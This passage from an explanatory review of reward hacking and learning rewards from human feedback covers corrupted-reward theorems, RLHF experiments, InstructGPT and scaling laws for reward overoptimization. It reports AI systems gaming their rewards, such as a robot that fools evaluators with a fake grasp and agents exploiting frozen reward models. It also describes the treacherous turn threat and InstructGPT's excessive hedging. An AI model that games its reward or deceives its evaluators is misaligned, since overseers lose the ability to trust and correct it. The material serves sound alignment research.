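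Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. Their second theorem is more troubling because it assumes an easy environment with plenty of good states, where the agent can reach every state and at most two are corrupt. In some such environments, an agent that maximizes observed reward still loses, in the long run, 1 − 1/n of the reward per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do equally badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

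Better information can solve the problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the shower's reward only while in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. Suppose it can also learn about the shower elsewhere, for instance from a person's evaluation or from stories. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent gets information about the shower from more than 2q states, a majority vote must give the right answer. With one corrupt state, information from three states is enough. Everitt and colleagues also recommended weaker optimization, in which the agent chooses at random among states with a high observed reward. If 100 states look good and two are corrupt, such an agent goes wrong 2% of the time, while one that always chooses the highest observed reward may go wrong every time.

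These theorems apply equally to a race result and to the whole of human morality, so they support the robustness claim whether or not the goal is hard to encode. Everitt and colleagues did start from an encoding problem, noting that a machine might need to learn "cleanliness" because it is hard to measure and quantify objectively. Their majority vote works best against faulty sensors. People who consistently misjudge something would give the same wrong answer from every vantage point, and Everitt and colleagues wrote that such errors probably call for different assumptions. A year later, Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar limit, showing that behavior alone cannot separate a person's mistakes from their goals.

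### Why the new description spread

Amodei and colleagues explained that they had chosen problems "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. They contrasted their empirical work with MIRI's, which they called more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning. They also wrote that research on reward hacking had been mainly theoretical and that experiments might make it clearer and more relevant.

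Other researchers took up the invitation. Everitt and colleagues published a shorter version of their paper at IJCAI, a long-established general conference on AI. They called *Concrete Problems* a notable exception to earlier work because it argued that corrupt rewards were likely even in systems far less capable than those theorists had imagined. Two of them, Krakovna and Shane Legg, had commented on *Concrete Problems* before publication, and both later helped write DeepMind's post on specification gaming. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) supplied small test environments, each with a reward visible to the agent and a performance function hidden from it. Two standard learning algorithms optimized the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the hidden function in the specification tests. The vocabulary also spread beyond AI safety. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for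 AI* (2020) used the four Goodhart variants to describe the harm that overemphasizing metrics does in business and online.

These sources record aims, venues and citations, but they don't establish why readers were persuaded. The most likely reason is that the robustness claim was much easier to test. In a gridworld or a boat race, a researcher can write down both the true objective and the proxy and measure the gap between them, but nobody had a true score for human values. Engineers could also accept the new description without believing in superintelligence, because they could watch a boat-racing agent circle a lagoon while its boat burned. The growth of reinforcement learning probably helped too, by producing more agents whose failures researchers could learn from.

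It is less likely that anyone had refuted the older view. *Concrete Problems* contains no argument that human values are simpler than MIRI supposed, and its section on side effects assumes that common sense is hard to formalize. But the preference for testable cases affected the evidence. Researchers could measure the gap between reward and goal only where they could state the goal, so their experiments mostly used simple goals and had little bearing on whether a machine could learn complex ones.

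## Rewards learned from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind announced a method that let people train a system by judging its behavior, without writing a reward. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard step in training chatbots. It made it practical to test whether a machine could use people's judgments to learn what they want. It also created a new kind of proxy, a network's prediction of those judgments, which a system could exploit like any other proxy.

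### From two clips to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which three processes run side by side. In the first, an agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a neural network, the reward model. In the second, a person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the third, training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices made so far. As the agent improves, the person sees new kinds of clips to judge.

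The person never gives a number, so the researchers needed a rule that connects rewards to choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips, then

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a 50% probability that the person picks the first clip, while totals of 3 and 1 give 88%. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the person's choice. With totals of 3 and 1, this penalty is 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second, so surprising choices change the network most. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Because only the difference between reward totals matters, a learned reward has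 no natural zero point.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers assumed that a person chooses at random 10% of the time, so the probability P becomes 0.9P + 0.05 and never exceeds 95%. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently.

Similar methods already existed, and the main advance was making one cheap enough to use in deep reinforcement learning. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Reducing the human work further would have saved little.

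### What 900 choices could teach

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The agent did better than one trained on the true score in the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, but never got past the first level of Q*bert.

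The researchers then tried behaviors that had no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They gave this feedback themselves, whereas contractors had judged most of the earlier tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

OpenAI's researchers also wrote a backflip reward by hand. It took them two hours and fits in a few lines of code, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly than the one trained on human feedback. That feedback consisted of about 900 choices between two clips, each carrying at most one bit of information. The backflip therefore shows that people can convey a goal without a formula, and sometimes faster than with one, but it is little evidence about goals as complex as human values. The Register's *OpenAI,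 DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported Dario Amodei's caution that the results were limited to very simple environments.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) responded to both the claim that human values are hard to encode and the claim that a reward must survive optimization. Its introduction explained that a simple hand-written reward often produces behavior that scores well without satisfying people's preferences. It connected this difficulty to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's article in *Scientific American* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together. The paper argued that successfully communicating "our actual objectives" to agents would be a significant step toward addressing those concerns. It ended with the hope that powerful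 systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

In the first sentence of its announcement, OpenAI likewise named two dangers: using a simple proxy for a complex goal, and getting the complex goal "a bit wrong". DeepMind (2017) also warned about goals that are slightly wrong. Neither company presented the two dangers as rival explanations in its announcement.

### An endless rally and a false grasp

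Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

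In this experiment, a program compared the clips using the game's true score, so the comparisons contained no human error. The goal, winning points at Pong, was also simple. But the reward model captured only part of the true reward, presumably because a beginner loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained little information about scoring. It failed when the agent's behavior moved away from the behavior in the clips used to train the reward model. This is better evidence for the robustness claim than the boat race, where nobody had measured how well the score tracked racing.

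OpenAI described a different kind of failure in a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its manipulator in front of the object, which from the camera's angle looked like a successful grasp. The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' judgments accurately, because they did think the robot had grasped the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image to help people judge depth, but such a remedy works only if someone notices that the evaluators have been fooled.

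These two failures need different remedies. New comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts people's judgments, but they can't correct judgments that are themselves wrong, as Christiano had pointed out in 2015 when he discussed the mistakes people make in pursuing their own goals.

### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested the value of continuing feedback more systematically in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They combined recordings of an expert player with up to 6,800 comparisons. A program generated most of these comparisons from the game's score. Their agents beat agents that only imitated the expert in seven of nine games and became superhuman in two, Pong and Enduro.

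The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although it had a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward rose sharply during training while its true score plummeted.

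Most of the reward models trained on computed comparisons had matched the true score reasonably well on the original agents' play, so the experiment comes close to a proper test of the robustness claim. When training and feedback continued together, annotators could mark an exploit as bad once it appeared often enough in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that continued human feedback can prevent it effectively in Atari games.

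Annotators sometimes created "reward pits" when they tried to encourage promising moves, and these trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized the character's death, although the game's score does not. The reward model learned that preference correctly, so whether it was wrong about the goal depends on whether it was supposed to learn what the annotators wanted or what the game's score rewards.

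### Learnable intentions as an assumption

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues made learned rewards the center of a research agenda. Their first assumption was that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar hope in his argument with Hibbard a decade earlier.

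If the assumption holds, a system can learn a reward that also penalizes side effects, resistance to being switched off and other unwanted behavior. Leike and colleagues called this a "one-stop solution" to specification problems. They gave a short proof that such a reward exists. If the system behaves as intended in at least one possible history, a reward given only for such histories will make the best policy behave as intended. The proof does not show that a network can represent this reward or learn it from a practical amount of feedback, and they treated both as open questions.

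They also suggested that more capable systems might be easier to teach values. A system that has already learned about cooperation, fairness and people's minds might need far less feedback than one that starts from scratch. This is a practical version of the point that human values may be quick to describe to a machine with a good model of people.

The same researchers were much less confident about robustness. They called the possibility of gaming the reward "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", and wrote that better reward models would solve the problem in principle but perhaps not in practice. They also described a "reward-result gap", in which a system behaves badly despite a correct reward, for example because it explored too little during training or later meets unfamiliar situations. This resembles the motivation claim, but it also includes ordinary failures to learn.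 They left the question of whose preferences a system should follow outside the agenda's scope.

Leike and colleagues treated the problem of encoding human values mainly as one that enough feedback could solve, and turned much of their attention to what could go wrong afterwards. This change of emphasis rested on their stated assumption that machines could learn human values, and they wrote that success was not guaranteed.

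For tasks too difficult for people to judge alone, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed first training AI assistants to help with the evaluation. A person evaluating a fantasy novel, for example, might use one assistant to summarize the plot and another to check character development. People would train these assistants with learned rewards too, since each has an easier task than writing the novel. It remained unclear whether small errors in the assistants would add up to large ones in the final system.

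### Summaries that improved and then got worse

Language was a harder test than Atari because no program can calculate how good a piece of writing is. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published an early experiment on summaries in 2019. The hired labelers liked the results, but the researchers considered them fairly poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labelers eventually agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

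The team collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a language model that could already write summaries. To keep this model from changing too much, they subtracted a penalty from its reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and r is the reward model's score. The ratio is the probability that the trained model π writes that summary divided by the probability that the starting model π₀ does. A summary that has become 100 times as likely, for instance, has its reward reduced by about 4.6β. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the trained model's summaries, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. A larger β allows less optimization but keeps the model closer to the kinds of summary that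 the reward model was trained to score.

Labelers preferred summaries from a model trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Labelers tended to favor longer summaries, but after the researchers adjusted for length, labelers still preferred the summaries from a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. The feedback-trained models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although their human feedback was all about Reddit posts.

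The reward model had learned subtle distinctions. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When people improved a summary with small edits, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. The model was also biased toward longer summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, it scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

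Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a learned reward could be optimized before it stopped improving the summaries. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties, which allowed more optimization. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, labelers liked them less while the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The overoptimized summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a vulgar plea for help. Summaries of other posts, on subjects such as a roommate's rent or a broken fridge, used nearly the same phrases. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

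This pattern supports the robustness claim, although the accuracy figures come from later reward models than the one that failed. A learned reward was still better than the usual hand-written one. ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, matched labelers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers also optimized both kinds of score by generating up to 2,048 summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Optimizing ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than optimizing the learned rewards did. But even the learned rewards had a limit as proxies, which later researchers measured with fitted curves.

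The team expected the encoding problem to return with harder tasks. They thought it was fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but wrote that goals people disagree about would require more care and feedback from the affected groups.

Overoptimization could also produce fluent text. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story from Christiano about an OpenAI model rewarded for positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every prompt toward a wedding party, which it treated as the most positive subject. Positive sentiment is not especially hard to describe, but maximizing it removed nearly everything else that makes a text useful.

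### InstructGPT and the preferences of forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a much wider range of tasks. The researchers started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned to predict text from the internet and often continued the text of a user's instruction instead of following it. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then optimized the language model to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty. They called the result InstructGPT.

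Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed some instructions about code and some written in languages other than English, although the feedback used to train it contained very little of either.

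The amount of human feedback was small. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers without ties carries at most log₂(9!) bits, or about 18.5, so the rankings contained at most about 610,000 bits in total, or less than 80 kilobytes. The demonstrations, which used roughly 13,000 prompts, supplied more information, but most of InstructGPT's ability to give useful answers must have come from GPT-3's original training. This is strong evidence against a version of the encoding claim in which people would have to spell out every consideration. It fits the idea that a small amount of feedback can be enough to specify what people want when a model has already learned a great deal about them.

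Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their labelers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labelers lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group that had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the labelers who trained it. But the researchers thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once.

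People's preferences were also an imperfect test of quality, since the evaluation relied largely on the same kind of judgment as the training. An answer that sounded right but was wrong might be rated highly in both. Ouyang and colleagues had sensibly told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, but the finished model hedged too much, and they suspected that the reward model had overlearned this instruction. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

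InstructGPT also followed most harmful requests, because the researchers had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training. When asked for toxic text, it gave more toxic answers than GPT-3 did. The model was doing what its feedback encouraged, so this was not reward hacking. The researchers gave truthfulness and harmlessness more weight in their final evaluation than in training, so the reward left out part of what they wanted.

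Ouyang and colleagues read their results as good news for practical alignment. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. They acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that might arise only with superhuman systems. A separate dispute later arose over whether GPT-4 had settled the question of encoding human values.

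### What researchers made of the method in 2023

By 2023, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, researchers disagreed about what it had achieved. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published that January, Christiano (2023) defended the early work as a first step. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to thought that training with expensive human evaluations was impractical. RLHF showed that it could work, and Christiano contrasted this approach with attempts to specify the human utility function formally. In Christiano's view, much of the earlier alignment research had focused on problems that RLHF already solved and had not addressed the important ways in which RLHF fails.

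Christiano expected those failures to come from the difficulty of judging consequences and from the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can act against its operators too quickly for them to respond. He therefore saw RLHF as a basis for better methods, such as giving human judges help from AI, and warned against automatically treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

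Critics objected that RLHF hides problems because it trains systems to avoid behavior that looks bad, even if the behavior that replaces it is worse but looks fine. The robot's false grasp is a small example. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, or train a model with weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the results. His reply is convincing for research, where stronger evaluators can be arranged, but less reassuring for a system whose work nobody can check.

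Later that year, Nathan Lambert and colleagues argued in "The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback" that RLHF combines costs, rewards and preferences without much examination, although these are different concepts with different histories in control theory, economics and philosophy. The Bradley-Terry formula, for instance, gives every answer a single score, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also doesn't specify how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. This criticism revives part of the encoding claim, because it concerns what a score can express rather than how a system might exploit it.

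*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a post about a 2023 survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, states that RLHF "offers new capabilities but faces many old problems". The survey covers both the difficulty of encoding human values and the effects of optimization, without giving priority to either. Its list of problems includes the difficulty of representing even one person's values as a reward function, the reward hacking that results from optimizing an imperfect proxy, and the possibility that a system trained on entirely correct rewards will still behave badly once people start to use it.

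## How much optimization a learned reward can bear, 2020 to 2026

In OpenAI's 2020 experiment on summaries, quality rose and then fell as training pushed the predicted scores higher. Nobody could predict where quality would start to fall, because measuring it at each point required many new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense by running their experiment without human judges.

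### A network in place of people

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model in place of human labelers, marking the answer with the higher score as the better one in each pair of answers to a prompt. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, the researchers could optimize a proxy as hard as they liked and check the true reward at every stage, which a test of the robustness claim requires.

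They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, without any training. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without the usual KL penalty. In both cases they measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For best-of-n, a formula gives it directly:

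KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The starting model has a reward of 0, and the researchers fitted the constants a and b for each proxy. The constant a describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The table shows the results of the first formula for the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

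| d | KL divergence | Roughly the best of | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 answer | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 answers | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 answers | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 answers | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million answers | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and returns to zero at twice that distance. At that point, picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million is no better than taking the first answer, even though the proxy score has risen throughout. With reinforcement learning, the curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. A better proxy has a smaller b. Halving b in the example moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height.

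Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it also predicted their later results for n up to 60,000 well. However, nobody has derived either formula from a theory of how neural networks make errors.

They did suggest what the constants mean. If a proxy's only fault were random noise, the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never fall, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. They therefore attributed the fall, and so the constant b, mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimization produces answers unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

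### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. b shrank smoothly enough as the number of parameters grew that the researchers could predict the highest true reward each size of proxy would allow. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger model gave better answers to begin with and so had less to gain, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same. The robustness claim is about strong optimizers, and in this experiment the more capable language model did not optimize the proxy more strongly.

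The KL penalty did not move the peak either. It let a model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the true reward, much as if training had stopped sooner. The researchers cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is useful for tracking optimization within one method but not for comparing methods.

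Fresh feedback should help more. Earlier experiments with Pong and other Atari games had shown that reward models fail less when people keep judging new behavior. Gao and colleagues used their second formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final true reward increases by

b d log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round and that the distances can be added together. Because a stays constant, new rounds would not remove the loss from random noise.

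Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and similar methods train a language model on people's comparisons in one step, so the reward is only implicit in the model's probabilities. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with three such methods, using the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's experiment and GPT-4 to judge quality. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Under loose KL limits, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the training data.

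Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, both fitted these results well, and about equally so. The pattern of rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact form. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to deterioration. Rafailov and colleagues also found that weaker models relied much more on the length of an answer, which suggests that limited capacity leads a model to rely on simple cues.

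### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model is a poor substitute for a person because it gives every answer a single, consistent score and has the same kind of architecture as the proxies that learn from it. The true objective in the experiment is, by construction, one that a 6-billion-parameter network can represent, so the results can't show how hard human values are to encode. They do show that a proxy can fail under optimization even when a somewhat larger network represents the true objective exactly.

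The gold model also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues called this their main limitation and cited the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. In the synthetic experiment, the gold model's score counts as the truth even for a bizarre answer that any person would reject. With real people, a learned reward probably reaches its limit after less optimization than these curves suggest.

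The researchers also doubted that their models could manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

### How much robustness more data buys

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Up to a constant factor, the largest possible gain in true reward grows as

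√min{K, log M},

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow and M is the number of comparisons. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developers could safely optimize more. If log M is smaller, more optimization achieves nothing useful, and only more data can help.

The formula comes from a simple model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the answers suit any given prompt. (The set-up is close to one that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy used in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) to study how optimization ends in catastrophe.) Aouad and colleagues proved that no method, however it uses the comparisons, can gain more than

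σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The intuition for the part about data is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Nothing is known about answers outside the comparisons, so choosing one of them yields only an average reward. The researchers also proved that the right set of comparisons and the right proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit, even if the labels are noisy.

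The limit on the gain rises slowly as comparisons are added. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose σ is 1 and one answer in a hundred suits the prompt. The limit is then about 3.9 with 100,000 comparisons, about 4.4 with a million, and about 4.9 with 10 million. Doubling it from 3.9 would take roughly 800 trillion comparisons.

Developers can also use the result to decide how hard to optimize. The KL budget should increase by the same amount as log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, this corresponds to choosing from about ten times as many answers. More data therefore lets developers optimize much harder, but the extra optimization adds less and less true reward.

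To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each proxy achieved when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better than the proposed formula. With the larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage over log M. These results support strongly diminishing returns much more firmly than they support this particular curve.

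The proof assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about other answers, except what the fraction p allows for. Real reward models generalize, which is the main reason for training them, so the assumption might make the limit too pessimistic. However, the experiments used real networks and still found slow growth. The theorem also requires the comparison pairs to be fixed in advance, without regard to the rewards, so it does not cover continued feedback on new behavior, which worked in Atari. Aouad and colleagues left this adaptive collection of feedback, and tests with real human preferences, to future work.

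In the theoretical model, the true reward levels off instead of falling. The proxy in the proof gives every unfamiliar answer an average score, so optimizing it doesn't favor those answers. This suggests that a shortage of data doesn't by itself make optimization harmful. The harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from proxies that gave high scores to answers unlike any in their training data. Aouad and colleagues report that existing methods that make a proxy more conservative, such as combining several reward models, can reduce overoptimization.

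### What happens to the values a reward omits

Well before these measurements, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyzed a proxy reward that includes only some of the attributes people care about. In their model, each attribute has a lowest possible level, and limited resources force the system to make trade-offs. Their first theorem shows that if the proxy always increases with the attributes it includes, and optimization settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. This happens because the system can raise the proxy by moving resources from any omitted attribute still above its minimum to an included one.

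A proxy that includes nine of ten attributes is therefore no safer for the tenth than a proxy that includes only one of those nine. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's argument that missing a single component of value could ruin the future.

How much this costs depends on how low the attribute can go. Suppose a delivery robot trades speed s against care c, both measured relative to today, and s + c cannot exceed 0. The true value is

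2 − e^(−s) − e^(−c),

so each extra unit of speed is worth less than the one before, while each lost unit of care costs more. The reward mentions only speed. If care can fall by no more than 1 unit, the true value drops from 0 to about −1.1. If it can fall by 5 units, the true value drops to about −146. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the robot's reach has changed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which such losses are unlimited. Roughly, the achievable states with at least a given true value must form a bounded set, so that gains elsewhere cannot make up for unlimited losses in one attribute. The robot meets this condition, but a planner whose values add up and trade one for one does not, and can ignore an attribute without doing harm. Skalse and colleagues summarize the assumptions as decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity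 cost, which are common in economics but do not hold everywhere.

This result connects the encoding and robustness claims more closely than the experiments do. An omission causes the failure, as in the encoding claim, but the omission becomes disastrous only when the system can shift resources far. The paper's toy environments produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues later measured. The theory applies most directly to hand-written rewards, since a learned reward has no explicit list of the features it includes. Gao and colleagues still thought their proxies' extremal failures resembled this kind of failure, because a network may fail to depend on a feature that matters.

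### Why almost every proxy can be hacked in principle

Skalse and colleagues proved a more general but more abstract theorem, that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, meaning that it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. A simple version of the argument uses a policy that chooses at random between two others. Suppose the best policy scores 10 on both rewards, the worst scores 0 on both, and a third has a true reward of 6 but a proxy score of 5. A robot that follows the best policy with probability 55% and the worst otherwise averages 5.5 on both. The third policy is therefore better than this mixture on the true reward but worse on the proxy. The same argument works whenever a policy's two scores differ, because some mixture of the best and worst policies always scores between them.

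Skalse and colleagues showed that the problem remains even when we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a competent learning algorithm will not settle on a bad one. Among policies whose reward is within a small margin of the best, a proxy that ranks any policy above another must rank all of them correctly to be unhackable. The same is true among policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic.

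However, the reversal in the example lowers true reward by only half a point, and it would still count under the theorem if it lowered it by a millionth of a point. A dishwashing reward that undervalues solving climate change would count too, although Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The experiments with gold models are much more informative about how much harm to expect, and they show that moderate optimization of an imperfect proxy usually helps.

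Skalse and colleagues recommended using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. They advised against treating a learned reward as a specification that is safe to optimize without limit.

### When a few enormous errors are enough

How bad the outcome gets depends on the size of the proxy's largest errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They found that whether a KL penalty protects V depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

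Suppose the proxy reward overrates the starting model's answers by more than t with probability 1/t². It then overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000. A new model that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least about 1 point of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. If it instead gave answers overrated by more than a million, one time in a million, it would gain just as much with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. In both cases nearly all its answers are the same as before, so its true value hardly changes.

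With still larger errors, a model's proxy reward can rise without limit while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error instead followed a standard normal distribution, which has light tails, the first of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 500, and the penalty would easily prevent it.

They also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without bound, even though the proxy is imperfect. This agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the harm from Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the error.

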